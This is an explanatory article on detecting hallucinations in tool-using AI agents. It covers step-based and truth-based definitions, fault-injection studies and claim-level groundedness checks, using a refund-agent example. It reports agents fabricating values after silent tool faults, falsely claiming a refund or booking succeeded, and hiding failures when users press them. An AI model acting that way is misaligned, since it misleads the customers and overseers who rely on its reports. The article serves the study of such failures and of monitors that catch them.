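# Detecting hallucinations in running AI agents: tool errors, flags and the limits of checking the final answer

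## What counts as a hallucination when a model works through tools?

An AI agent is a large language model that repeatedly calls software tools and reads what they return until it gives an answer. Companies use agents to write code, search records and answer customers. These models sometimes produce fluent text that is false or unsupported by anything they have read, which researchers call a hallucination. A chatbot that hallucinates gives a wrong sentence, but an agent may pay the wrong amount or say that a payment went through when it didn't.

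Detecting hallucinations in a running agent means examining its work as it happens and raising a flag when a step, a claim or the whole task record looks suspect. The detector can be a few lines of ordinary code that check whether an order number exists, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model prompted to assess the first one's work. How good a detector is depends on what it is supposed to find, and researchers disagree about that.

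### The loop and the tool boundary

A language model cannot look up an order. It can only write text, and some of that text can be a request for a lookup. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation from the company behind the Claude models, calls the arrangement a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take. The model writes a structured request that names an operation and fills in the inputs. The developer's code then runs the operation and sends the result back into the conversation. (A few tools, web search among them, run on Anthropic's own servers, but the model still only asks.)

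The harness is the software that carries requests and results between the model and its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. If it replies with a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model writes a message, which can take hundreds of calls.

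Take an invented example, a shop's refund agent. A customer writes that her kettle is faulty and asks for her money back on order 4417. The shop's instructions tell the agent to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. A good run goes like this:

1. The agent reasons that it needs the details and calls the order lookup with the number 4417. The lookup returns: one kettle, $84, delivered nine days ago.
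2. It calls the eligibility check for 4417, which returns: eligible for a full refund.
3. It calls the refund tool with 4417 and $84, which returns: refund accepted.
4. It writes to the customer that it has refunded $84 to her card.

Each of the first three items is a step, made up of one thought, one tool call and its result. The full record, including the final answer, is a run (papers often call it a "trajectory"). The tool boundary is where the model's call goes out to the tool and the result comes back.

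Apart from the order number, everything the agent knows about order 4417 came through the tool. Anthropic notes that Claude receives only the description and result of a developer's tool, never the code behind it. If a database fault makes the lookup wrongly return $48, nothing in the text the model receives shows that the amount is wrong.

What an agent says it did can also differ from what it did. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The guide defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. A false success occurs when an agent claims a task is done but the state of the system shows otherwise.

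### Unsupported, or untrue?

In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), Badave, Borse and colleagues collected 225 runs of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks, such as looking for anomalies in a chiller's sensor data, and wrote down a formal definition of what they were looking for. Let $g_t$ be what the model produces at step $t$, its thought or its tool call. The step contains a hallucination if

$$g_t \not\models E_t \;\lor\; g_t \not\models K \;\lor\; g_t \not\models \mathrm{role}(a_t)$$

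Here $E_t$ is the set of tool results from earlier steps, $K$ is the task specification, and $\mathrm{role}(a_t)$ is the job of $a_t$, the agent acting at step $t$. The symbol $\models$ means that every entity, value and claim in the content appears in the source or follows from it, and that the content obeys any rules in the source. The symbol $\not\models$ means that at least one of these conditions fails. The final answer must meet the same conditions.

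At step 3 of the refund run, the call passes because the $84 is in the evidence. A $94 refund would fail because it contradicts the evidence, and a refund without the eligibility check would fail because it doesn't follow the task. If the shop had separate agents for deliveries and payments, a refund by the delivery agent would fail because it is outside that agent's role, even if the amount were the correct $84.

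Taken literally, the formula is too strict. At step 1 there are no earlier tool results, so the order number 4417, which came from the customer, has no support in $E_1$. Because the three conditions are joined by "or", this alone would make a good first call count as a hallucination. The instructions that Badave and colleagues wrote for their LLM judge are looser and work better. They tell the judge to check whether the prompt, the observations or the available tools support the content at all. Under these instructions, an order number may come from the customer or from a tool, but the agent can't make it up. The action must also respect the task's rules and the agent's role.

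The evidence in this definition is the record of the run, which can differ from what is still in the model's prompt. Bolin describes how Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version once it passes a size limit. An agent that reports $84 as $94 after such a replacement has hallucinated, even if the original figure is no longer in its prompt.

A rival definition asks about truth instead of support. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied coding agents and looked at what each tool call takes for granted: that a file exists, say, or that a software package is installed. Their hallucination set for an action $a$ in a state $s$ is the set of those assumptions that are false,

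$$H(a,s) = \{\,p \in \phi(a) : \psi(p,s) = \text{false}\,\}$$

where $\phi(a)$ lists the assumptions and $\psi$ checks each one against the real workspace. The call is a hallucination if the set has anything in it.

The two definitions can disagree in either direction. Suppose the customer mistypes her order number and no such order exists. The agent's lookup has support in the task but assumes something false, so it counts as a hallucination under Shan and colleagues' definition but not under Badave and colleagues'. If the agent instead invents an order number that turns out to be correct, the lookup counts as a hallucination only under Badave and colleagues' definition. Shan and colleagues' truth-based definition has a large practical advantage for a detector, because ordinary code can check whether a file exists. The advantage is smaller for a claim like "you qualify for a refund".

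Research on chatbots already made a similar distinction. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe the two usual categories: factuality hallucinations conflict with verifiable facts about the world, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user supplied. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) class agent hallucinations as faithfulness hallucinations, because spotting one means checking content against the run, and general knowledge is little help. For example, a model can't learn the price of kettle number 4417 from its training data.

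Lin and colleagues use a much broader definition, which covers "fictitious or erroneous operations" in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents, including cases where the agent misunderstands a vague request. Most agent mistakes fit that definition, so a flag based on it shows little more than that something went wrong. The narrower definition is more useful here, in which a hallucination is content the model produces that its evidence, task or role does not support.

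### Failures that are not hallucinations

A tool failure is not in itself a hallucination. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example of a failure that is reported correctly. A weather service is down, the developer's code returns the error text and marks the call as failed, and the model tells the user that it could not retrieve the weather. The user does not get the weather, but the model has not hallucinated, because the tool result supports everything in its reply.

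Badave and colleagues told their human reviewers to count an agent's failure as a hallucination only when there was clear evidence that the agent had fabricated information. Repetition, inefficient routes and agents correcting their own mistakes did not count. The instructions for their LLM judge also say not to flag an agent for choosing an available but second-best tool or for correctly reporting a limitation. Even so, the judge sometimes labelled an agent's plain report of a tool error as a factual hallucination.

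In Anthropic's format, the error marker and the content of a tool result are both optional, so a tool can return nothing and still produce a valid reply. A tool can therefore fail with an explicit error (a loud fault) or with a well-formed reply that is wrong, partial or empty and has no error (a silent fault).

In one of the chiller runs, the task was to find anomalies in a week of water-flow data. The agent downloaded the data, confirmed that the right sensor was there, and called the anomaly detector, which returned an empty string. The summarizing agent then reported that there were anomalies. The empty string was a tool failure, but the report was a hallucination, in this case a fabrication, because it stated as fact a specific result that no tool had produced. An answer such as "the detector returned nothing, so I can't say" would have been fine.

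Reasoning errors are harder to classify. Suppose the shop charges a 10% restocking fee and the agent calculates that $84 less 10% is $74.60, when it is $75.60. The agent invented no source and misread no result, so many people would call this a plain arithmetic mistake. But nothing in the evidence supports $74.60 either. Badave and colleagues count a conclusion that does not follow from its premises as a type of hallucination, while Shan and colleagues leave out reasoning flaws that execute successfully. There is probably no clear boundary. Whatever the label, an error that never reaches a call or a claim does little harm, but one that reaches the refund tool leaves the customer a dollar short.

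### Where the falsehood gets in

An agent can make a faulty call by picking the wrong tool, such as looking the order up a second time when it should have checked eligibility, or by giving the right tool a wrong argument, such as $94 instead of $84. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a tool-selection hallucination and the second a tool-usage hallucination. It also gives evidence that many of these errors come from a tendency to call tools by the names the model expects. Replacing the correct tool with an equivalent under another name raised the share of queries on which four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool from between 4% and 9% to between 20% and 31%.

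The third way is for the agent to skip a call. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk similar to the invented shop, with seven tools and a written procedure. Its refund tool is designed to pay out even if no one has checked the order's eligibility, as a real payment system would. If the agent skips that check on a full-price refund, the customer still receives the right amount and the same message, word for word, as in a clean run.

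After a call, the tool may return a wrong result, such as the $48 from the faulty database, and the agent may use it as given. Or the tool may return the right result and the agent may misread it. Qiu and colleagues put misreading in a separate class, perception hallucination, in which the agent plans and calls correctly but then misinterprets, omits or distorts what came back. The customer can end up with $48 in either case, but only in the second did the model produce the error, and only then does the run's record contain evidence against it.

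The report to the customer comes last. The agent may say it has refunded $84 when the refund tool returned nothing, or when it never called the tool. It may also get everything else right but promise something that appears in no policy or tool result, such as a voucher with her next order. Mohammadi also injected this fault.

### Two classifications that disagree

Badave and colleagues sort hallucinations into five types, and label steps as well as whole runs:

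- Factual: the content contradicts the true data. The agent writes that the kettle cost $94.
- Referential: the content refers to something absent from the earlier steps, such as a discount the agent "found" when no step found one.
- Logical: the conclusion does not follow. The kettle arrived nine days ago, the return window is thirty days, therefore it is too late.
- Procedural: the agent skips, reorders or fabricates a required step, or claims to have completed one that is not in the record.
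- Scope: an agent acts outside its job, like the delivery agent issuing refunds.

The types are ordered by what a detector needs to see. It can detect a factual hallucination from a single step and the true data. For referential and logical hallucinations it needs the history of the run, for procedural ones it also needs the prescribed procedure, and for scope violations it needs a description of who may do what. Of the hallucinated runs, 48.7% showed more than one type. Procedural hallucinations were the most common, at 38.5% of all labels.

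The types are less clearly defined than the formal notation suggests. The instructions for the LLM judge define "scope" as answering a different question or changing the target of the task, which is not the same as one agent doing another's job.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations by the kind of work in which the error arose. It has five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use), divided into 14 sub-categories, and a collection of 693 runs from seven agent frameworks. The larger difference is that it counts a run as hallucinated if, and only if, the final answer differs from the known correct answer. It then attributes the hallucination to the earliest step whose correction would lead to a right answer if the run continued from there.

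Neither paper includes a refund agent, so the table gives the nearest fit for each kind of error. The last column applies only when the final answer is wrong.

| Where the error enters | Badave and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Procedural, if it displaces a required step | Tool use |
| Wrong argument | Factual or referential | Tool use |
| Call never made | Procedural | Tool use |
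| Wrong result returned | Outside the definition | Retrieval |
| Right result misread | Factual | Retrieval or reasoning |
| False report of what was done | Procedural and factual | No category of its own; retrieval is closest |

An agent that skips the eligibility check and refunds the correct $84 has committed a procedural hallucination under the step-based definition, but not a hallucination under the answer-based one. An agent that passes on a wrong price from the faulty database has hallucinated only under the answer-based definition. Badave and colleagues assume that tools report faithfully, so this case falls outside their analysis, whereas Liu and colleagues have a sub-category for retrieving incorrect context. Liu and colleagues also have a sub-category for errors that start with the user, which would cover the mistyped order number. When an agent openly gives up, Badave and colleagues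 can record an honest failure, whereas Liu and colleagues removed runs that ended without a task-completing response because they considered such failures easy to spot.

Shan and colleagues give a rough idea of how often the two kinds of label would diverge on real runs of coding agents. Among 4,398 runs, 46.6% of those that failed their task contained at least one hallucinated tool call, as did 32.3% of those that succeeded. A label based on the final answer would count those successful runs as clean. When the agent recovered from a hallucinated call, it took a median of three steps. Most of the calls did limited damage because they usually led to an error message, whereas a skipped eligibility check produces none.

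One advantage of the answer-based label is that people can apply it consistently. Liu and colleagues' annotators initially agreed on whether there was a hallucination in 98.9% of runs, as one would expect when the job is to compare an answer with a key. They agreed on which step was responsible 77.9% of the time. In Badave and colleagues' data, the human reviewer and the LLM judge agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.456, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and kappa fell to 0.176 for referential hallucinations. Any detector tested on that data is scored against those labels, so some of its apparent errors will be disagreement about the label.

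A detector on live traffic should still use the step-based definition, because no answer key exists while the refund agent is running. The detector has only the record so far, the shop's instructions and the agent's job to check against.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 requests, and ten of the runs contain a hallucination. A detector flags twelve runs, of which eight contain a hallucination and four do not.

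Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound runs that it flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4%. Many papers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which here is 0.73. Liu and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for finding bad runs with the F1 for recognizing sound ones. The detector here scores 0.85 on macro-F1, so F1 scores should not be compared with macro-F1 scores.

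High recall alone doesn't show that a judge can tell faulty runs from clean ones. One judge that Mohammadi tested, a small model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 clean ones. Precision has a different weakness because it also depends on the base rate, which is how common real failures are in the traffic.

Many detectors give each run a suspicion score and flag runs that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold raises recall but lets in more false alarms. AUROC measures the scoring independently of the threshold. It is the chance that a random bad run scores higher than a random sound one. Suppose two bad refund runs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one sound run, all but 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives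 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A judge that answers only yes or no doesn't rank runs, which is why Badave and colleagues report no AUROC for theirs.

A detector's score also depends on whether each case is a whole run or a single step. If the agent refunded the wrong amount and the detector flags the run but blames the eligibility check, it has caught the hallucinated run but named the wrong step. Liu and colleagues score the two separately, and the best of the 13 models they tested named the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs.

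## Do agents notice when a tool fails or returns wrong data?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents usually notice when a tool returns an error message, but much less often when it returns a wrong result that looks normal, so there is still a need for a separate detector. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) reported the problem earlier, finding that language models often accepted wrong answers from a calculator that gave no sign of failure. The newer experiments put similar faults in the middle of longer tasks, where the agent is carrying out a plan and nobody asks it whether the tool is working.

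### Breaking a tool on purpose

Tool failures are hard to study in ordinary traffic because they are unpredictable and often nobody knows what the correct result would have been. Researchers therefore use fault injection, which means placing a layer of software between the agent and its tools to make a chosen call fail in a chosen way. The layer can block the call, delay it, or change its result before the agent receives it. In the refund example, the lookup could return the correct $84 for order 4417, and the layer could change it to $48. The experimenter then knows exactly where the run went wrong and what the agent should have seen.

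*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes one such layer for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. For every call, the layer reads the tool's name and arguments, uses a seeded random draw to determine whether to interfere, carries out the result, and logs what it did. It requires no changes to the agent or the tools.

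Faults also differ in how long they last. An agent may get past a timeout by retrying, but retrying won't fix a missing permission, so the agent has to find another route or say that it can't finish.

### The error message makes most of the difference

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested directly whether agents depend on the error message. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose simulated file systems, trading accounts and booking services run as real code. Six models did the tasks in 1,920 runs, each with one of four faults or none:

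- Timeout: the call fails with a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the tool disappears, and the call returns a notice that it is unavailable.
- Renamed parameter: the call fails with an error about an unknown argument.
- Silent corruption: the call succeeds, but a number in the result moves by 20% to 60%, a list loses an item, or a field changes. Returning $48 instead of $84 would qualify.

The fault fired once, and later calls worked normally. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which it never fired, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool. An LLM judge, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge agreed with a human on 85.9% of the 92 runs that both labelled (kappa 0.69).

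Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with a corrupted value. The rates for the three faults with error messages were within one percentage point of each other, even though one calls for a retry, another for a new plan and the third for a reworded call. Timing doesn't explain the gap between explicit errors and corrupted values, since timeouts and corruption occurred at the same median step.

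The 58.8% probably flatters the agents. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. If they raise false alarms at that rate whatever the tool returns, the share of corrupted results they really noticed is

$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44$$

The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors. The correction is rough because false alarms may not be independent of real ones, but it suggests that agents miss more than half of the plausible wrong values.

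*AgentCheck* (2026), a second benchmark, shows a similar split. Five agent setups passed about nine in ten tests when the tool failed to execute properly, but about half when the data was faulty.

Prompting the agent to check tool results did little to improve detection. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary version and 2.5 points in the reasoning version, neither distinguishable from zero. Detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning did improve detection in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but those models had only a single output to accept or reject. Kraishan tested one wording on one model family, so a better prompt might still help.

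Missing a corrupted value also did surprisingly little damage to the simulated environment. After silent corruption, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a clean run of the same model and task, while two clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. But comparing end states doesn't catch every error. A wrong value that the agent only reads affects what it tells the user, not the environment. If it wrongly tells a customer that her kettle cost $48, for example, the shop's database stays the same.

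*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolated the error signal in another way. The researchers asked for exact values, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable one. The result's status was sometimes "error" and sometimes "ok". They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value the result could not support or gave a made-up excuse, such as a policy against sharing balances. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to rely on the tool, none of its answers were dishonest if the status was "error", but 3.5% to 45.3% were if it was "ok", depending on what the result contained.

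The top figure comes from results in which a redaction marker replaced the value, and the label includes answers that repeat the marker as if it were the balance. A user would spot many of those, but would have more trouble spotting an out-of-date value, for which the rate was 18.6%.

In this setting, Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% by changing the prompt. They required the model to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before answering, and listed the kinds of result that count as failed. This probably worked where Kraishan's instruction didn't because the faults were easier to recognize. A model can match an empty or redacted result against a list, but a wrong price, such as $48 for a kettle, looks plausible.

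### Silent ingestion

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents tell the user in their final answers. They built 30 multi-step tasks around real files and databases and a local web server, with eight tools and nine types of fault. Every task had a second route to the right answer. Four models produced 2,100 runs with a fault. An LLM judge compared each final answer with the known correct one and graded it as correct, as an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result), or as fabricated.

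Their term "fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, including bad data that an agent faithfully passes on. This is broader than fabrication in the strict sense.

Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 25.9% of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, Llama 3.1 70B in 18.7% and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. A model's success rate is a poor predictor of how it fails. Haiku was right almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. The type of fault explained more of the variation than the model did, but neither explained most of it.

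| Fault | If the agent retries | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
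| Script exits with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Permission errors were the hardest to get past, but agents mostly admitted they had failed. Partial data, usually a result cut off partway, led to by far the most fabrication. The measured rate was 38.3%, but the true rate is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it changed nothing. For example, some calls had returned only a single row, which could not be cut.

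Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts the faulty data the first time it sees it, without retrying the call or reporting a problem, and bases its answer on that data. The rival explanation is that agents retry a broken call repeatedly, run low on steps and then make something up.

The best evidence for silent ingestion is an experiment that varied the content of the faulty result while keeping the tasks, the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, fell only from 37% to 33%.

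Agents that retried more often fabricated less, but this is partly because of the types of fault they faced. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. A cut-off result doesn't visibly fail, so runs with partial data fall into the low-retry group almost by definition and raise its rate. With permission and login errors alone, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

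In 609 runs, a tool call returned a partial or malformed result. The agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of them. Most of these agents used the data and continued, without first encountering a string of errors. Only 55 runs repeated the call more often, too few to show whether repeating it helps.

Kaynar and colleagues also tried an honesty prompt, which told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. It cut fabrication after permission errors from 15% to 6%, but on partial data fabrication went from 38% to 40%. Silent ingestion would produce this result, because an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table has no reason to think the instruction applies. The monitor they built to supervise the agents also helped least on partial data.

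A truncated result is most dangerous when the agent can still get an answer from it. In many of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, enough rows survived to calculate a total or an average. Sethi and colleagues' results broke off before the requested value, so the agent had nothing to report, and truncation led to the lowest rate of dishonest answers among their silent faults, 3.5%.

### Does reasoning help?

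Reasoning models write out their working before they answer or act. Results from the two main studies seem to conflict on whether this helps an agent catch a bad result. Kraishan paired each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family, on the same task and fault. Over 450 pairs, the reasoning models treated the faulty result as a problem less often, by 9.3 percentage points. But when Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

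Kraishan roughly compared a lot of reasoning with a little, while Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. Kraishan's pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Models released separately can differ in training as well as in how much they reason. The prompt also told all the models to work step by step, so the non-thinking ones could still comment on a result before their next call. Kaynar and colleagues kept each model the same and made it output actions with no written thought.

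The studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan scored what the agent wrote immediately after the fault, so an agent that recognized the problem but said nothing counted as not noticing. Kaynar and colleagues avoided this by scoring the final answer. Kraishan's method could miss cases where a reasoning model identified a bad result in its separate thinking and went straight to a different call. The reasoning models did change their next action more often, by 10.4 points, which fits that explanation. Kraishan prefers the explanation that extra deliberation helps a model think of alternatives more than it helps it check a value. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

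So both results can hold, and neither study found that reasoning made agents succeed more often. In Kraishan's pairs, recovery differed by 2.4 points, well within the noise. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs, agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time with written reasoning and 45.5% without. Without reasoning, however, fabrications replaced some of the honest failures, which fell from 37.1% to 28.9%.

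Kraishan's finding is also the less certain of the two. Much of it comes from the Qwen pair, where the drop was 16.6 points. The 4.0-point drop for DeepSeek is not distinguishable from zero, and the 6.2-point drop for Claude is not statistically significant in an alternative analysis. On this evidence, developers shouldn't remove an agent's written reasoning to save money, but they also shouldn't rely on a reasoning model to catch bad data.

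### Stronger models

Kraishan used 24 tasks and Kaynar and colleagues used 30, and most of their models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Size alone may not help much. Iannillo and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks with and without faults. Across both models, faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score. But they tested only two models from one developer, and the best current models are much more capable than either.

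The strongest models now do very well with explicit errors. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents small jobs on a private copy of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and injected mostly explicit faults such as rate limits and server errors. In the later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, even without advice on how to recover. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, completed 67 of 96 runs under the same policy, while Opus completed 84. The prompt supplied the exact text the agents had to write, so the jobs tested persistence and procedure more than judgment.

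An agent that sees an error may still not report it honestly. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed models a request together with a visible tool failure and had people grade the replies. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed a success it could not support in 34.0% of replies, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 25.0%. These claims came mainly from prompts in which the user demanded a forced choice or asked the agent to hide the failure. With neutral prompts, the rate of such claims was close to zero. The overall rates therefore mostly measure how readily a model gives in to a user, which is a separate problem from failing to notice an error.

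Silent faults still mislead recent models. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models on simulated airline and retail customer service, in 1,191 runs with faults. One fault changed a round-trip booking so that the return flight came before the outbound one. Both dates were in the same tool result, so the agent could have spotted the error without another call. In all 149 runs in the main analysis, across all five models, the agent used the false date.

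Another fault made the booking tool report success without changing the reservation. Agents treated the change as made in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never looked at the reservation again, and in 27 it looked only after relying on the false report. In the other 17, it had already seen the unchanged reservation. Most of these agents therefore failed to check before relying on the report, which calls for a different remedy than checking and then disregarding the result. Fault-injection studies that report only how often agents adopted a false value don't separate these two failures.

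Whether an agent checks a tool's report depends heavily on the model and the interface. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs, and accepted the false report of success in one. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted it in all 25 of its runs. He and colleagues removed an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. The number of runs in which agents reread it before using the information then fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which they accepted the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

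Results are similar in data analysis. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) left the source tables correct but altered what the tool returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. GPT-5.4-mini, tested in three agent frameworks, succeeded more than 90% of the time with unaltered output, but its success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the output was altered. On the numerical tasks with altered output, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 68% to 85% of the time, compared with 32% to 62% for GPT-5.4-mini in the same frameworks. A stronger model can clearly help, but none of these results shows a model that reliably notices wrong data when it looks plausible.

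Tao and Yin also found that an ordinary retry can correct the answer, but only if the tool works correctly the second time. In a controlled test, all 48 retries with clean data succeeded, and none succeeded when the relevant data was still corrupted.

### Faults that nobody injected

All of these rates depend on which faults researchers chose. The weakness with silent faults would matter less if real tools nearly always failed with a clear error. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on bug reports and discussions from 1,774 public tool repositories. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the failures, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays or missing replies 9.7%. These shares probably understate silent faults, because people only report bugs they notice.

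In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific databases and analysis tools, mostly in biology, that agents can reach through a platform called ToolUniverse. A language model searched the documentation for likely gaps, an agent ran test queries, and two of the researchers checked the outcomes by hand. Of 198 test cases, 91 were confirmed silent failures, in which the result was incomplete, altered or ambiguous without warning.

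Of these, 52 arose in the API, the interface through which programs reach a database. It often left out fields or search options that the database's own website offered. Another 25 arose in the wrapper, the code that adapts the API for agents. The ClinVar wrapper, for example, dropped the marker showing which laboratory submissions counted toward the overall classification of a genetic variant. Agent misreadings were much rarer. In one, the agent read a score of 500 as a raw count, but the documentation defined the score as $-10\log_{10} q$, where $q$ is a measure of statistical significance, so 500 meant $q = 10^{-50}$.

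One search interface returned at most 1,000 records from a database with more than 61,000. An agent using it can correctly say that it found 1,000 records, but it doesn't have the evidence to say that these are all the records. Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally disclosed obvious failures but often didn't mention that results might be truncated.

The 91 cases show that silent faults arise in working tools without anyone injecting them, and that most of the faults found here were present before the model read the result. The rate of 91 in 198 is a poor guide to how often this happens with ordinary scientific queries, because the researchers picked tools that already had suspected problems and wrote queries to expose them.

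## How do the usual checks on a final answer work?

The detectors companies most often attach to a live system take its final answer and some supporting text as input. Developers designed most of them for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's prompt for it to answer from. In an agent, tool results can take the place of those passages, so a check built for documents can compare the refund agent's message with what the order lookup returned.

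### Testing each claim against the supplied text

A groundedness check needs the answer, the text the model received and usually the user's question. Suppose the refund agent writes: "Your $94 kettle arrived nine days ago and qualifies for a full refund. The refund has gone through, and you'll get a voucher with your next order." The tool results show an $84 kettle, delivered nine days ago and eligible for a full refund, and a refund that the payment system accepted. The check has three stages:

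1. Split. A language model breaks the message into claims that make sense on their own. Here there are five: the price, the delivery date, the eligibility, the completed refund and the voucher.
2. Test. A model compares each claim with the supplied text, which may entail the claim (imply that it is true), contradict it or do neither. Here the text entails three claims, contradicts the price and contains nothing about a voucher.
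3. Combine. A rule turns the five labels into a score or a flag.

Splitting an answer into claims works well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and the model missed three claims that the answers contained.

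Testing is harder, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over a long text. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the text into overlapping passages and has an LLM judge test every claim against every passage, then against the full text. In the paper's example, a policy lets new customers with a verified identity extend a free trial once, by seven days. No single passage contains all of those conditions, so the claim looks unsupported until the judge reads the whole policy. With five claims and three passages, this takes 20 judgments, 15 on passages and five on the full text. The checker in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) saves money by using a small model trained to recognize entailment, which makes one quick pass for each pair of claim and passage.

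The rule for combining the labels matters too. The judge prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) scores an answer as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported claims} + 0.5 \times \text{partially supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The refund message scores 3/5, or 0.6, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 despite the wrong price and the invented voucher. An answer with 20 claims, one of them false, would score 0.95. Yu and colleagues instead flag an answer if any claim fails. Their rule can catch the single false claim, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims, independently of one another, will flag about a third of sound answers with 20 claims. *GSAR* (2026) also objects that averaging counts a claim backed by a value from a tool the same as one backed only by general knowledge.

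Some checkers score the whole answer without splitting it into claims. HHEM, a small model trained by the search company Vectara, compares the answer with the source text and returns one consistency score. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested both approaches on four sets of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on sound summaries and on hallucinated ones, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it judged separate claims and 77.4% with its best prompt for whole summaries. A version of the MiniCheck detector with 355 million parameters did better on claims (68.8%) than on whole summaries (62.5%). Splitting seems to help some small models but may be unnecessary for a strong judge.
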